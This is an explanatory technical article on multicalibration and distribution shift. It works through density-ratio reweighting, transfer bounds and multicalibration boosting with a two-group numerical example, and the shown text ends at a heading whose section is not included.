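# Multicalibration under distribution shift: when predictors calibrated across many groups stay valid on new populations

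## Calibration, groups and kinds of distribution shift

A predictor that outputs probabilities is multicalibrated if its predictions are right on average within each of many overlapping groups, at every level of prediction. Computer scientists introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. Researchers now also use it to study distribution shift, the common situation in which someone fits a predictor to data from one population and applies it to another. For example, a hospital may adopt a risk score that a different hospital developed, or a bank may keep using a credit model from before a recession. The population that supplies the training data is called the source, and the population to which the predictor is then applied is called the target.

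### Calibration and level sets

X denotes the covariates, which are the recorded facts about a case (age, income, blood pressure), and Y denotes the label, which is 1 if the event of interest happens and 0 if it does not. A predictor is a function f that maps covariates to a number between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor would return E[Y | X = x], the true rate of the event among cases with covariates x. The data show only whether the event happened in each case, not this rate, so any check on f has to compare average predictions with average labels over some set of cases.

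Calibration makes the comparison on sets that f itself produces. A level set consists of all the points to which f gives the same value v, and f is calibrated if, for every such value,

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the standard example of a calibrated forecaster, where it rains on 60% of the days forecast to have a 60% chance of rain. They also show how calibration helps with decisions. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 0.9 and carrying a needless umbrella is a loss of 0.1. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.9p without an umbrella and 0.1(1 − p) with one, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever p is at least 0.1. For someone who has only a calibrated forecast, applying the same rule to the forecast is still the best choice, even if the forecast is not the true probability for that particular day.

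Calibration is a weak test of a predictor's quality, though. If f assigns everyone the overall base rate E[Y], its only level set is the whole population, whose average label is E[Y]. So f is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one case from another. Two calibrated forecasters can also give different probabilities for tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%, because their level sets contain different days.

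### A population with two groups

Suppose the source population is split equally between two groups, A and B, and the covariates record each person's group. The event happens to 70% of A and 30% of B. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone is calibrated, because the event rate in its only level set is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. But its prediction is 0.2 too low for A and 0.2 too high for B, and these errors cancel only because the groups are the same size.

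This is a milder version of an example from the paper that introduced multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, consider a population in which the event is certain for one half and impossible for the other, while the predictor assigns 1/2 throughout. (Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum were the other two authors; the paper came out at a conference in 2018, and later work usually cites it under that year.)

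They studied fairness across subgroups. They imagined a lender whose algorithm assesses most customers individually but gives every member of one poorer community the same low probability of repaying. If this probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictor is calibrated on the community, but the lender still denies loans to its creditworthy members. Checking calibration on a few groups defined by race or gender would not detect this problem. Requiring correct averages on every subset would, but that amounts to requiring perfect prediction, which no small sample can support.

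Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compromised by fixing a collection of groups that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as all conjunctions of four attributes or all small decision trees, and requiring calibration on every group in the collection. The groups may overlap, and they need not involve any protected attribute. The true rates E[Y | X = x] satisfy this requirement for any collection, so it never conflicts with accuracy.

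### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

To write this down, describe each group by a group function h, with h(x) = 1 for members and h(x) = 0 for everyone else, and let H be the class of group functions under consideration. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, set two conditions side by side. Multiaccuracy requires, for every h in H,

E[h(X)(Y − f(X))] ≈ 0.

Multicalibration requires the same thing inside each level set, that is, for every h in H and every value v,

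E[h(X)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] ≈ 0.

Averaging the second condition over all values v gives the first, so multicalibration implies multiaccuracy. If H contains the constant function h = 1, multicalibration also implies ordinary calibration.

For the constant predictor in the two-group population, the group function of A gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and that of B gives −0.1. The constant function gives 0, which is why the predictor passed the overall check. The predictor has only one level set, so the two conditions are equivalent here, and it fails both. A predictor that assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B satisfies both.

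A predictor can be multiaccurate without being multicalibrated if it gives different predictions to people with the same true rate. Suppose f assigns 0.3 to everyone in B, 0.9 to the half of A born in even months and 0.5 to the half born in odd months, although the true rate is 0.7 in both halves. The average prediction in A is 0.7, which matches the true rate, and f is multiaccurate for A and B. But only 70% of the people who receive 0.9 experience the event. Multiaccuracy therefore permits overconfidence within a group, a weakness that Gopalan and colleagues stress. They also note that multiaccuracy is easier to obtain, because minimising an ordinary squared or logistic loss over combinations of the group functions is enough, whereas full multicalibration needs more elaborate training and more data.

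So far, the group function h has been 1 for cases in a group and 0 for cases outside it. For distribution shift, the important step is to let h take any real value. Roth's draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, *Uncertain*, explains why the definition needs no change. When h is a 0/1 function, exact calibration among the members of a group is equivalent to h(X)(Y − v) averaging zero over the level set, and the second condition still makes sense when h(x) is 1.6 or 0.4. A nonnegative h with average 1 acts as a set of weights. Averages under those weights are averages in a population where cases with h(x) = 2 are twice as common as in the source. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats group functions as ways of identifying subpopulations by reweighting.

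The conditions are linear in h, so a predictor that satisfies them exactly for A and for B also satisfies them for infinitely many mixtures of the two, namely every weighting that is constant within A and constant within B.

### Measuring the error

Real predictors meet these conditions only approximately, and there are two usual ways of adding up the misses. For plain calibration Roth defines an absolute and a squared version,

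K1(f) = Σ_v P(f(X) = v) · |v − E[Y | f(X) = v]|,

K2(f) = Σ_v P(f(X) = v) · (v − E[Y | f(X) = v])²,

where the sum runs over the values that f takes. He assumes that there are finitely many of them, which rounding can always arrange. Each version bounds the other:

K2(f) ≤ K1(f) ≤ √K2(f).

The left-hand inequality holds because each gap lies between 0 and 1, so squaring cannot increase it. The right-hand one follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average gap is at most the square root of the average squared gap. If half of the predictions are exact and the other half are 0.4 away from the true rate, all in the same level set, then K1 is 0.2, K2 is 0.08 and √K2 is about 0.28. Squared guarantees therefore look tighter than they are, since a K2 of 0.01 ensures only that the average gap is at most 0.1.

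Machine-learning papers usually report K1, which they call expected calibration error. K1 can change sharply when predictions barely change. In the two-group population, changing the constant predictor from 0.5 to 0.501 in A and 0.499 in B splits its single level set in two and raises K1 from 0 to 0.199, although no prediction moves by more than 0.001. Gopalan and Hu list this lack of robustness as one of the measure's defects. In this example, the jump reveals an error that was already present.

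With a group function in play, the squared version becomes

K2(f, h) = Σ_v P(f(X) = v) · (E[h(X)(Y − v) | f(X) = v])²,

and Wu and colleagues, like Roth, call f α-approximately multicalibrated if K2(f, h) ≤ α for every h in H. The absolute version K1(f, h) replaces the square with an absolute value. The bound K1 ≤ √K2 survives for any h. The bound K2 ≤ K1 needs h to stay between −1 and 1, and if h can reach size B, it weakens to K2 ≤ B · K1.

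The size of h also matters because doubling h doubles K1(f, h) and quadruples K2(f, h), even though the predictor has not changed. If H contains every multiple of its members, any nonzero error can be made arbitrarily large, so Roth insists that an approximate guarantee come with a bound on the functions it covers.

These guarantees are also weak for small groups. The constant predictor misses by 0.2 inside group A, but K1(f, h) is only 0.1 and K2(f, h) only 0.01, because both weight the miss by A's share of the population. For a group that makes up 1% of the source, K2(f, h) ≤ 0.0001 allows any error inside the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring error relative to the size of the group, but as a result their learning guarantees cover only groups above a minimum share of the population.

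### Three kinds of shift

Let p_S(x, y) be the distribution of covariates and labels in the source and p_T(x, y) the distribution in the target. Any such distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the covariates changes but the distribution of the label given the covariates stays the same, so p_T(x, y) = p_T(x) p_S(y | x). For example, a clinic in a retirement town might adopt a risk score developed in a university town. The clinic's patients are older, but a seventy-year-old with the same test results has the same risk in both towns.

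Under label shift, the label distribution changes but the distribution of features given the label stays fixed, so p_T(x, y) = p_T(y) p_S(x | y). For example, a larger share of the people in a doctor's waiting room have flu during flu season, but flu causes the same fever and cough as in summer.

Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes. In a recession, for example, borrowers with the same income and credit history default more often than they did before. Wu and colleagues regard concept shift as especially common in tabular data, where variables are missing or confounded. Suppose that half of group A smokes, that the event rate is 0.9 among its smokers and 0.5 among the rest, and that the records omit smoking. The overall rate in A is 0.7. In a target population where only a quarter of A smokes, it is 0.6. The event rates for smokers and non-smokers are the same in both populations, but the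 same recorded covariates now go with a different rate because the proportion of smokers has changed.

The two-group population can undergo all three:

| Population | Share in A | Event rate in A | Event rate in B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Covariate shift: A grows to 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Label shift: the event becomes more common, at 80% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
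| Concept shift: fewer smokers in A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The label-shift row is calculated from the source, where 70% of the people who experience the event belong to A, as do 30% of those who do not. Label shift keeps these two percentages fixed. If the event now happens to 80% of people, A's share of the population is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the event rate within A is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. So label shift normally changes p(y | x) as well, and by the definition above it then counts as a concept shift with a very particular structure. Covariate shift alone does not change the rates within the groups.

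### The density ratio

The density ratio at a point is the target density divided by the source density, p_T/p_S. Weighting by this ratio turns source averages into target averages. For any quantity g, the weighted source average is the sum of p_S · (p_T/p_S) · g. The source density cancels, leaving the sum of p_T · g, which is the target average of g.

Under covariate shift, the factor p(y | x) also cancels, so the ratio is p_T(x)/p_S(x), a function of the covariates alone. When A grows from 50% to 80% of the population, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 on A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 on B. Weighting the source labels by this ratio gives the overall rate in the target, 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62, without using any target labels. This ratio can also serve as a group function, which is why a guarantee about groups can extend to new populations.

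In the label-shift row, the weights are again 1.6 and 0.4, but they depend on the label. The weight is 1.6 for people who experience the event and 0.4 for those who do not. In the concept-shift row, the weight depends on both group and label. It is 0.6/0.7, about 0.86, for members of A who experience the event, 0.4/0.3, about 1.33, for members of A who do not, and 1 for everyone in B. Neither set of weights can be written as a function of the covariates alone, which is why Wu and colleagues allow group functions h(x, y) that also depend on the label.

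The density ratio does not exist if the target contains a kind of case that the source lacks, because the denominator is zero where the numerator is positive. Reweighting changes how much the source cases count, but it cannot supply the missing ones. Suppose a trial enrols only adults and a tenth of the eventual patients are children. The event rate among the children could be anything from 0 to 1, which moves the overall rate in the target by up to 0.1, and the trial data would look the same in every case. Cases that occur only in the source do no harm, because their weight is zero.

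The ratio can exist but be of little practical help when the source contains very few members of a group. For example, a group that makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target has a weight of 100. A source sample of 10,000 people would include about ten members of that group, and they would account for about a tenth of the total weight in any estimate for the target.

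## Why the guarantee carries over when the covariates change

The errors of a multicalibrated predictor average to about zero under many weightings of the source distribution. Under covariate shift, the target distribution is the source reweighted by the density ratio. If the class of group functions contains that ratio, the errors also average to about zero on the target, and establishing this requires no target labels.

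### The reweighting identity

Write w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) for the density ratio, and E_S and E_T for averages over the source and the target. Let r(x) = E[Y | X = x] − f(x) be the predictor's conditional error, that is, the gap between the true rate at x and the prediction there. Covariate shift leaves the true rate at each x alone, so r is the same function in both populations. When the covariates take finitely many values (otherwise integrals replace the sums),

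E_T[Y − f(X)] = Σ_x p_T(x) r(x)

= Σ_x p_S(x) w(x) r(x)

= E_S[w(X)(Y − f(X))].

The last line is the quantity in the multiaccuracy condition, with w as the group function. So if w belongs to H and |E_S[h(X)(Y − f(X))]| ≤ α for every h in H, the average prediction on the target is within α of the true rate there.

In the two-group population, the constant predictor's errors of 0.2 on A and −0.2 on B cancel on the source. When A grows to 80%, with weights of 1.6 and 0.4, they give

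0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12,

which is the gap between its prediction of 0.5 and the target's true rate of 0.62. If A makes up a share q of the target, the error is 0.4q − 0.2, so an even split is the only mix for which this predictor gets the average right. The predictor that assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B has no conditional error in either group, and no choice of weights can produce one.

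Multiaccuracy doesn't require exact predictions. The earlier predictor assigns 0.9 or 0.5 in A, depending on birth month, and 0.3 in B, and its errors cancel within A. As long as the two halves of A stay equal in size, the ratio is constant on A and the average prediction on the target is still correct: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

### Average, calibration and multicalibration on the target

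A correct average is a modest result, and the same identity can deliver more if the class is richer. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, write multicalibration in a form that makes the extension short. They let a group function c(f(x), x) depend on the prediction as well as on the covariates, and require |E_S[c(f(X), X)(f(X) − Y)]| ≤ α for every c in the class. If every c ignores the prediction, this is multiaccuracy. Since the prediction is itself determined by x, the derivation above still works with c inside the average:

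E_T[c(f(X), X)(Y − f(X))] = E_S[w(X) c(f(X), X)(Y − f(X))].

The source class therefore has to contain the product w · c to guarantee a small error under c on the target. For the overall average, c is 1 and the product is w, so multiaccuracy is enough.

Calibration on the target needs products of w with functions of the prediction. Let c be 1 on the level sets where the predictions are too low for the target and −1 where they are too high. The left-hand side then adds up the misses without letting them cancel, and the identity becomes

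K1(f) on the target = K1(f, w) on the source.

Roth derives the same equation by applying the reweighting identity inside each level set. So if K1(f, h) ≤ α on the source for every h in H, and H contains w, the calibration error on the target is at most α. Multiaccuracy does not give this bound. The birth-month predictor has the right average on the target, but it predicts 0.9 for 40% of people there and 0.5 for another 40%, when the true rate for both is 0.7. Its calibration error rises from 0.10 on the source to 0.16 on the target because the badly calibrated group makes up a larger share of the target.

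Roth uses the absolute error here, and the squared version would not carry over unchanged. For each level set, K2 squares the weighted error and divides by the level set's share of the population, which changes between the source and the target. A level set with 10% of the source but 1% of the target contributes ten times as much to K2 on the target as it did to K2(f, w) on the source. The squared guarantee K2(f, w) ≤ α still implies that K1 on the target is at most √α.

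Multicalibration on the target requires errors to average out within groups there too. By Roth's transfer lemma, if f is α-approximately multicalibrated on the source for H, measured by K1, then it is α-approximately multicalibrated on the target for the functions h/w with h in H. To recover all of H on the target, H must contain w · h whenever it contains h, so that dividing by w gives back h. Wu and colleagues impose this condition for a whole set of possible targets by requiring H to be closed under multiplication by each target's density ratio.

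The weightings that are constant within A and constant within B satisfy the closure condition, because the product of two such functions is also constant within each group. Other natural classes, such as the linear functions of age, do not. Suppose H is this class, and the target population is older than the source in such a way that w is also linear in age. Then w belongs to H, so the predictor is calibrated on the target. But w times age is quadratic and falls outside H, so the guarantee on the target does not extend to weightings by age.

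Exact closure also causes a problem when the guarantee is approximate. A class that contains the constant 1 and is closed under multiplication by w also contains w², w³ and so on, and where w is 1.6, w¹⁰ is about 110. Applying one tolerance to all of these functions would force the error in A almost to zero. Wu and colleagues avoid this by applying the tolerance only to members of the class that stay between −1 and 1. For a single shift, the source class only needs to contain w · c for each c of interest on the target.

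If H contains only the ratio, a predictor can be calibrated on the target without being multicalibrated there. The predictor that assigns 0.62 to everyone meets the source condition exactly and is calibrated on the target, but it is 0.08 too low for A and 0.32 too high for B. The table gives the errors of all four predictors on the target with 80% in A.

| Predictor | What holds on the source | Error of the average | Calibration error K1 | K1 with A as the group |
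|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | Calibration | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 or 0.5 in A by birth month, 0.3 in B | Multiaccuracy for A and B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.62 for everyone | Multicalibration for w alone | 0 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 0.7 in A, 0.3 in B | Multicalibration for A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration on the target lets someone evaluate decisions without target labels. For any rule that chooses an action from the prediction, they can estimate the expected loss on unlabelled target cases by treating f(x) as the true probability. Roth proves that if the calibration error on the target is at most α, this estimate is off by at most α times a factor that depends on the losses. To compute the factor, the loss when the event happens is added to the loss when it does not for each available action, and the largest sum is used. For the umbrella decision the factor is 0.9, so a calibration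 error of 0.02 puts the estimated loss within 0.018 of the real one.

The birth-month predictor is correct only on average, so it can misstate how often a decision rule is wrong. Suppose a rule forecasts the event for everyone whose prediction is at least 0.6. If the predictions were correct probabilities, the rule would be wrong for 30% of the target population. It is wrong for 46%, and the difference of 0.16 equals the calibration error.

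### When the class contains only an approximation of the ratio

Whoever trains the predictor usually does not know the target in advance, so H is unlikely to contain w exactly. Suppose instead that it contains some h for which h/λ is close to w, where λ is a positive scale. Adding and subtracting h/λ gives

E_T[Y − f(X)] = E_S[(w(X) − h(X)/λ)(Y − f(X))] + (1/λ) E_S[h(X)(Y − f(X))].

Multiaccuracy on the source limits the last term to α/λ. In the term before it, w and h depend only on the covariates, so the conditional error r(X) can stand in for Y − f(X). With ‖g‖ short for the root mean square √E_S[g(X)²], the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

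|E_T[Y − f(X)]| ≤ ‖w − h/λ‖ · ‖r‖ + α/λ.

This bound holds for every h in H and every positive λ, so we can use the pair that makes it smallest. If |r| is at most R, we can also replace the product of the two root mean squares with R times the average of |w − h/λ|.

The effect of the mismatch between w and h/λ scales with the predictor's conditional error, so the more accurate the predictor, the less closely the class has to match the shift. For example, suppose an analyst expects the target to be 75% A and uses a class that contains only the corresponding ratio, 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B. Assigning 0.6 to everyone satisfies the source condition exactly. If the target turns out to be 80% A, the ratio is off by 0.1 in each group and ‖r‖ is about 0.224, so the bound is about 0.022, compared with an actual error of 0.02.

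Roth's similar lemma for calibration bounds K1 on the target by α plus the source average of |w − h|, for the best h in H. In the example this gives 0.1. The lemma is looser because it uses only that labels and predictions differ by at most 1, so the bound is no tighter when the predictor is accurate. The sharper argument also works inside each level set. It bounds the calibration error by α/λ plus the source average of |w − h/λ| · |r|, provided α bounds K1(f, h).

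The scale λ is needed because a tolerance is meaningful only for functions of limited size. If every function in H lies between 0 and 1, H can contain the ratio with values 1.6 and 0.4 only after it is scaled down, for example to 1 on A and 0.25 on B. Then λ is 0.625, and a source tolerance of 0.01 becomes 0.01/0.625 = 0.016 on the target. If the ratio reaches 100, λ can be at most 0.01 and the same tolerance becomes at least 1, which guarantees nothing for predictions between 0 and 1.

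Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, start from a given class H and use this bound to find the targets it covers. Any nonnegative h in H that is not zero everywhere defines a target with density p_S(x)h(x)/E_S[h(X)]. Its density ratio is h/E_S[h(X)], so there is no mismatch, and the error on that target is at most α/E_S[h(X)]. If h is the indicator of a group, the target is that group alone and the bound is α divided by the group's share of the source, so the guarantee is again weak for small groups.

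### Ye and Li's general theorem

In Theorem 9, Ye and Li extend the approximation bound to quantities other than averages, to multicalibration on the target, and to several sources. They replace Y − f(X) with a general score s(Y, f(X)), which is f(X) − Y for averages. If f predicts a quantile at level τ, the score is 1 − τ when the label is at or below the prediction and −τ otherwise. The theorem then bounds how far the coverage on the target is from τ.

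They split the score into a part s1 that involves the prediction and a part s2 that involves only the label. The split allows a comparison with the standard alternative, in which an analyst estimates the density ratio for one particular target and reweights the source labels with it. If w̃ is the estimated ratio, that method has an error of |E_S[(w̃ − w)s2(Y)]|. For any h in H and any positive λ, Ye and Li show that the predictor's error on the target is at most

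M(‖w − h/λ‖ + ‖h/λ − w̃‖) + (reweighting error with w̃) + α/λ,

where M bounds the root mean squares of the conditional means of s1 and s2. If w̃ is itself in H, taking h = w̃ and λ = 1 reduces the bound to M‖w − w̃‖ plus the reweighting error plus α. A predictor trained without knowledge of the target is then not much worse than reweighting designed for it, provided that w̃ is close to w.

This comparison gives a looser bound. In the example with an expected 75% and an actual 80% in A, reweighting with the wrong ratio gives an average of 0.60 and an error of 0.02. M is 0.6, the size of the prediction, so the theorem allows an error of 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.08, although the predictor's real error is only 0.02. M measures the predictions and labels separately, so unlike ‖r‖, it does not shrink as they get closer to each other.

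The part of the theorem on transfer assumes that f is multicalibrated on the source for all products of a candidate ratio w̃ with a function c from some chosen class. Ye and Li obtain the candidates from propensity scores. The propensity score σ(x) is the probability that a point with covariates x, drawn from the pooled source and target data, comes from the target. With equally large samples, the ratio w is σ/(1 − σ). For any c in the chosen class,

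E_T[c · s] = E_S[w̃ · c · s] + E_S[(w − w̃) · c · s].

The source guarantee bounds the w̃ term by α. Ye and Li conclude that f is multicalibrated on the target for the chosen class, with tolerance α plus M² times the distance from w to the nearest candidate, where M also bounds the root mean square of c. This step needs a slightly stronger assumption than the theorem states, because the remaining term multiplies three quantities, and bounding the root mean squares of c and of the conditional score does not bound the root mean square of their product. If either c or the conditional score is bounded at every point, the argument holds up to a constant. For 0/1 groups and predictions between 0 and 1, the remaining term is at most ‖w − w̃‖.

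When the training data come from several sources, Ye and Li give each source m a ratio w_m, the target density divided by that source's density. Reweighting any one source by its ratio reproduces the target average, so a mixture of the reweighted sources does too. Their bound sums the mismatches, weighted by each source's share of the data, and multiplies α by the largest 1/λ_m, where λ_m is the scale for source m.

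That factor for α is justified only if the scales are equal or the error is small within each source separately. The assumed guarantee covers only the pooled data, where errors in different sources may cancel. Suppose two equally large sources have errors of 0.2 and −0.2 under h. The pooled error is 0, but with scales of 1 and 2 the combination is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

An analyst can avoid this problem by treating the pooled data as a single source with a single density ratio. Pooling also makes the coverage requirement easier to meet, because the pooled ratio exists if each part of the target appears in at least one source, while the separate ratios exist only if every source covers the whole target. For example, data from a children's hospital and an adult hospital can together cover a town that neither covers alone.

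### Where the argument fails

All of these derivations require the density ratio to exist. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the ratio-weighted calibration loss on the source equals the calibration loss on the target, provided the target density is zero wherever the source density is zero. If a share ε of the target lies where the source density is zero, the weights average 1 − ε over the source instead of 1, and the bound on the error of the average becomes α + ε. Enlarging H does not reduce ε.

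Very large ratios make weighted estimates noisy even when the source covers the target. *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes* warns that weighting trial results to represent a wider population can become highly unstable when some kinds of patient have almost no chance of being in the trial. A multicalibrated predictor does not use the weights to make predictions, but checking its error under w on a finite sample involves the same noise. Suppose the source sample has 10,000 people and every event rate is 0.7 or 0.3. For the target with weights 1.6 and 0.4, the weighted average error of a correct predictor has a standard error of about 0.005. For the earlier target in which a rare group has a weight of 100, the standard error is about 0.015, which is too large for the sample to confirm a tolerance of 0.01.

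A moderate ratio can also lie outside the class. Suppose 80% of the target population is in A, and all of those people were born in even months. The ratio is then 3.2 for members of A born in even months, 0 for those born in odd months and 0.4 on B, so no function that is constant within A matches it. The birth-month predictor, which is multiaccurate for A and B, now gives an average of 0.78 when the true rate is 0.62. The closest available weights are still 1.6 on A and 0.4 on B, and their average distance from the true ratio is 0.8. Multiplying this distance by a conditional error of 0.2 gives an approximation bound of 0.16, which equals the predictor's actual error.

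Ye and Li's simulations show the same dependence on the class. Ye and Li started from a linear model or a random forest and corrected it with an auditor, a learner that looks for group functions under which the errors do not average to zero. They then measured errors on selected subgroups and on reweighted populations, including one whose weights grew with the square of a covariate and one whose weights were concentrated around a single point. Auditors limited to constants or linear functions improved the predictions little, while decision trees reduced both the bias and the squared error much more. The simulations test how well the class matches the shape of the ratio, but they provide little evidence about extreme ratios because Ye and Li clipped the raw weights to between 0.1 and 10.

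Finally, the identity depends on the true rate at each x being the same in both populations. Write μ_S(x) and μ_T(x) for the rates in the source and the target. If they differ,

E_T[Y − f(X)] = E_S[w(X)(Y − f(X))] + E_T[μ_T(X) − μ_S(X)],

and no condition on group functions of the covariates controls the last term. In the concept-shift example, fewer members of A smoke and the event rate in A falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The groups keep their sizes, so w is 1 everywhere and the covariates give no sign of a change. The predictor that was exact on the source now gives an average of 0.50 when the true rate is 0.45. If A also grows to 80% of the population, it gives 0.62 when the true rate is 0.54. Wu and colleagues identify the underlying difficulty as the lack of a shared optimum: E[Y | X] differs between targets, so no single predictor can be the best one for all of them.

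## How the predictor is trained and which shifts it then covers

The transfer results assume a predictor that is already multicalibrated on the source. Researchers usually obtain one by repeatedly correcting an existing model, which is called multicalibration boosting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed the first version along with the definition of multicalibration, and Ye and Li analyse a general version. The procedure uses labelled source data and no target data. The functions it uses to search for errors determine which density ratios the finished predictor covers.

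### The audit-and-correct loop

The loop can start from any predictor f, whether a carefully trained model or a constant. It needs two sets of labelled source cases, a calibration set and a validation set. Each round of Ye and Li's version has four steps:

1. Divide the range of f into bands, such as 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on, and sort the calibration cases into them.
2. Within each band, fit an auditor to the errors f(X) − Y. The auditor is an ordinary learning method, such as linear regression or a small decision tree. It returns a function h that is positive where f seems too high and negative where f seems too low.
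3. On the validation set, find the band and function with the largest average of h(X)(f(X) − Y) in absolute value, and divide that average by the root mean square of h. Call the result the violation, Δ.
4. If Δ is above the tolerance α, replace f with f − ηh in that band, where η is the step size, and start again. Otherwise stop.

The division in step 3 keeps Δ the same when h is rescaled. If h picks out a group that makes up a share q of the source, Δ is √q times the average error in the group. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows an average error of 0.1 in a group that makes up 1% of the source. Without the division, the same tolerance would allow any average error in that group.

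For example, suppose the predictor is the constant 0.5 on the two-group population, and the auditor uses no bands and has only two functions, one equal to 1 for everyone and one equal to 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. For the second function, the average of h(X)(f(X) − Y) is initially 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. The root mean square of h is √0.5, so the violation is 0.141. The step that lowers the squared error most is η = −0.1/0.5 = −0.2, which raises the predictions in A to 0.7.

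| Corrections made | Prediction in A | Prediction in B | Largest violation | Next correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.141, on A | Add 0.2 in A |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.100, on everyone | Subtract 0.1 everywhere |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.071, on A | Add 0.1 in A |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.050, on everyone | Subtract 0.05 everywhere |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.035, on A | Add 0.05 in A |

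The second correction partly undoes the first, because lowering everyone's prediction moves A away from its true rate. But the errors halve every two rounds. With a tolerance of 0.01, the loop stops after eight corrections, with predictions of 0.6875 for A and 0.3125 for B.

This audit would miss the birth-month predictor's errors because they cancel within A. Dividing the predictions into bands of width 0.2 separates those of 0.9 from those of 0.5. In the top band, A's function has a violation of 0.25 × 0.2/√0.25 = 0.1, and the loop lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.7. The next round raises the prediction of 0.5 to 0.7, which makes the predictor exact.

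### LSBoost

*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) reduces the loop to repeated ordinary regression. Its algorithm, LSBoost, rounds all predictions to a grid, so that f has finitely many level sets. In each round it regresses the label on the covariates separately within each level set, using functions from a class H, and rounds the fitted values to get the new predictions. It stops when a round barely lowers the mean squared error. If H contains the functions that are constant within A and within B, one round takes the constant predictor to 0.7 and 0.3 (up to rounding), because the regression fits both groups at once.

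Regression works here because every violation is an opportunity to reduce squared error. Suppose that on the level set with value v,

E[h(X)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = a > 0.

Predicting v + ηh(X) instead of v lowers the mean squared error on that level set by 2ηa − η²E[h(X)² | f(X) = v]. The best η makes this reduction a²/E[h(X)² | f(X) = v], which is positive. Globus-Harris and colleagues also prove a converse. If f is calibrated and some h in H has a mean squared error lower than that of v by b on a level set, then h has a violation of at least b/2 there. Combining the two results requires H to be closed under rescaling and adding constants, as linear functions and regression trees are. For such a class, a calibrated predictor is multicalibrated exactly when no function in H has a lower mean squared error than the constant v on any level set.

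LSBoost stops after at most 2B/α rounds, with K2(f, h) ≤ α for every h in H whose square never exceeds B. To cover the density ratio of 1.6 on group A and 0.4 on group B, the bound B must be at least 1.6² = 2.56. With a tolerance of α = 0.01, LSBoost then takes at most 512 rounds, but the calibration error on the target is only guaranteed to be at most 0.1, because K1 can be as large as √K2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a tolerance of 0.0001 and up to 51,200 rounds. These are worst-case counts, and the two-group example took only one round.

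Globus-Harris and colleagues also show that multicalibration makes a predictor fully accurate exactly when, on every set of cases where the true rates vary, some function in H predicts better than the best constant. The conditional error is then zero, and the predictor is valid under every covariate shift that has a density ratio, even if H does not contain the ratio. Having many functions in H isn't enough. For example, a constant predictor is approximately multicalibrated for a very large collection of randomly chosen groups, because the groups all have about the same event rate.

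### Which density ratios the auditor covers

In a single round the auditor can return only the functions in its own class, but the corrections add up. Ye and Li define the span F as everything that sums of these functions can produce or approximate. They prove that, with suitable step sizes and an auditor that keeps finding a fixed fraction of the largest violation, the predictor converges to a limit f∞ with

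E[h(X)(f∞(X) − Y)] = 0 for every h in F.

For squared loss, f∞ is the predictor closest in mean square to the true rates among those that add a function in F to the starting model. In the two-group example, the auditor's class has no function for B, but its span contains the indicator of B, which is 1 minus the indicator of A. The predictions for B therefore converge to 0.3.

If the auditor's functions depend only on the covariates, this condition is multiaccuracy for the whole span. The averages are then correct on every target whose density ratio is in F. If the auditor works within bands, the span also contains functions restricted to a band, and the result approximates multicalibration.

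The choice of auditor therefore determines which shifts the theory covers. With a fixed list of groups, the span contains only weighted sums of the group indicators, and more rounds do not enlarge it. Decision stumps (trees with a single split) have a much larger span. A sum of k stumps on one covariate is a step function with up to k + 1 intervals, so sums of stumps on age can approximate any ordinary reweighting by age.

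But stumps cannot represent interactions. Suppose two yes/no covariates divide the source into four equal parts, and the event rate is 0.7 when the covariates agree and 0.3 when they differ. A constant prediction of 0.5 is right on average for either value of either covariate, so an auditor that fits stumps stops immediately. In a target where the covariates agree in 80% of cases, the true rate is 0.62 and the prediction is off by 0.12. A tree with two levels of splits can separate cases where the covariates agree from cases where they differ.

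An auditor can't correct for a variable missing from its data. When Ye and Li ran simulations in which neither the starting model nor the auditor had the variables defining the groups, the average error within groups barely improved, even with tree auditors. A change in the proportions of such groups can cause a concept shift, as with the unrecorded smokers in A.

The starting model still matters for density ratios outside the span, because the loop does not change the part of the error that is uncorrelated with F. An accurate starting model keeps that part small, which also keeps the approximation bound small.

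### Rounds, sample size and the stopping rule

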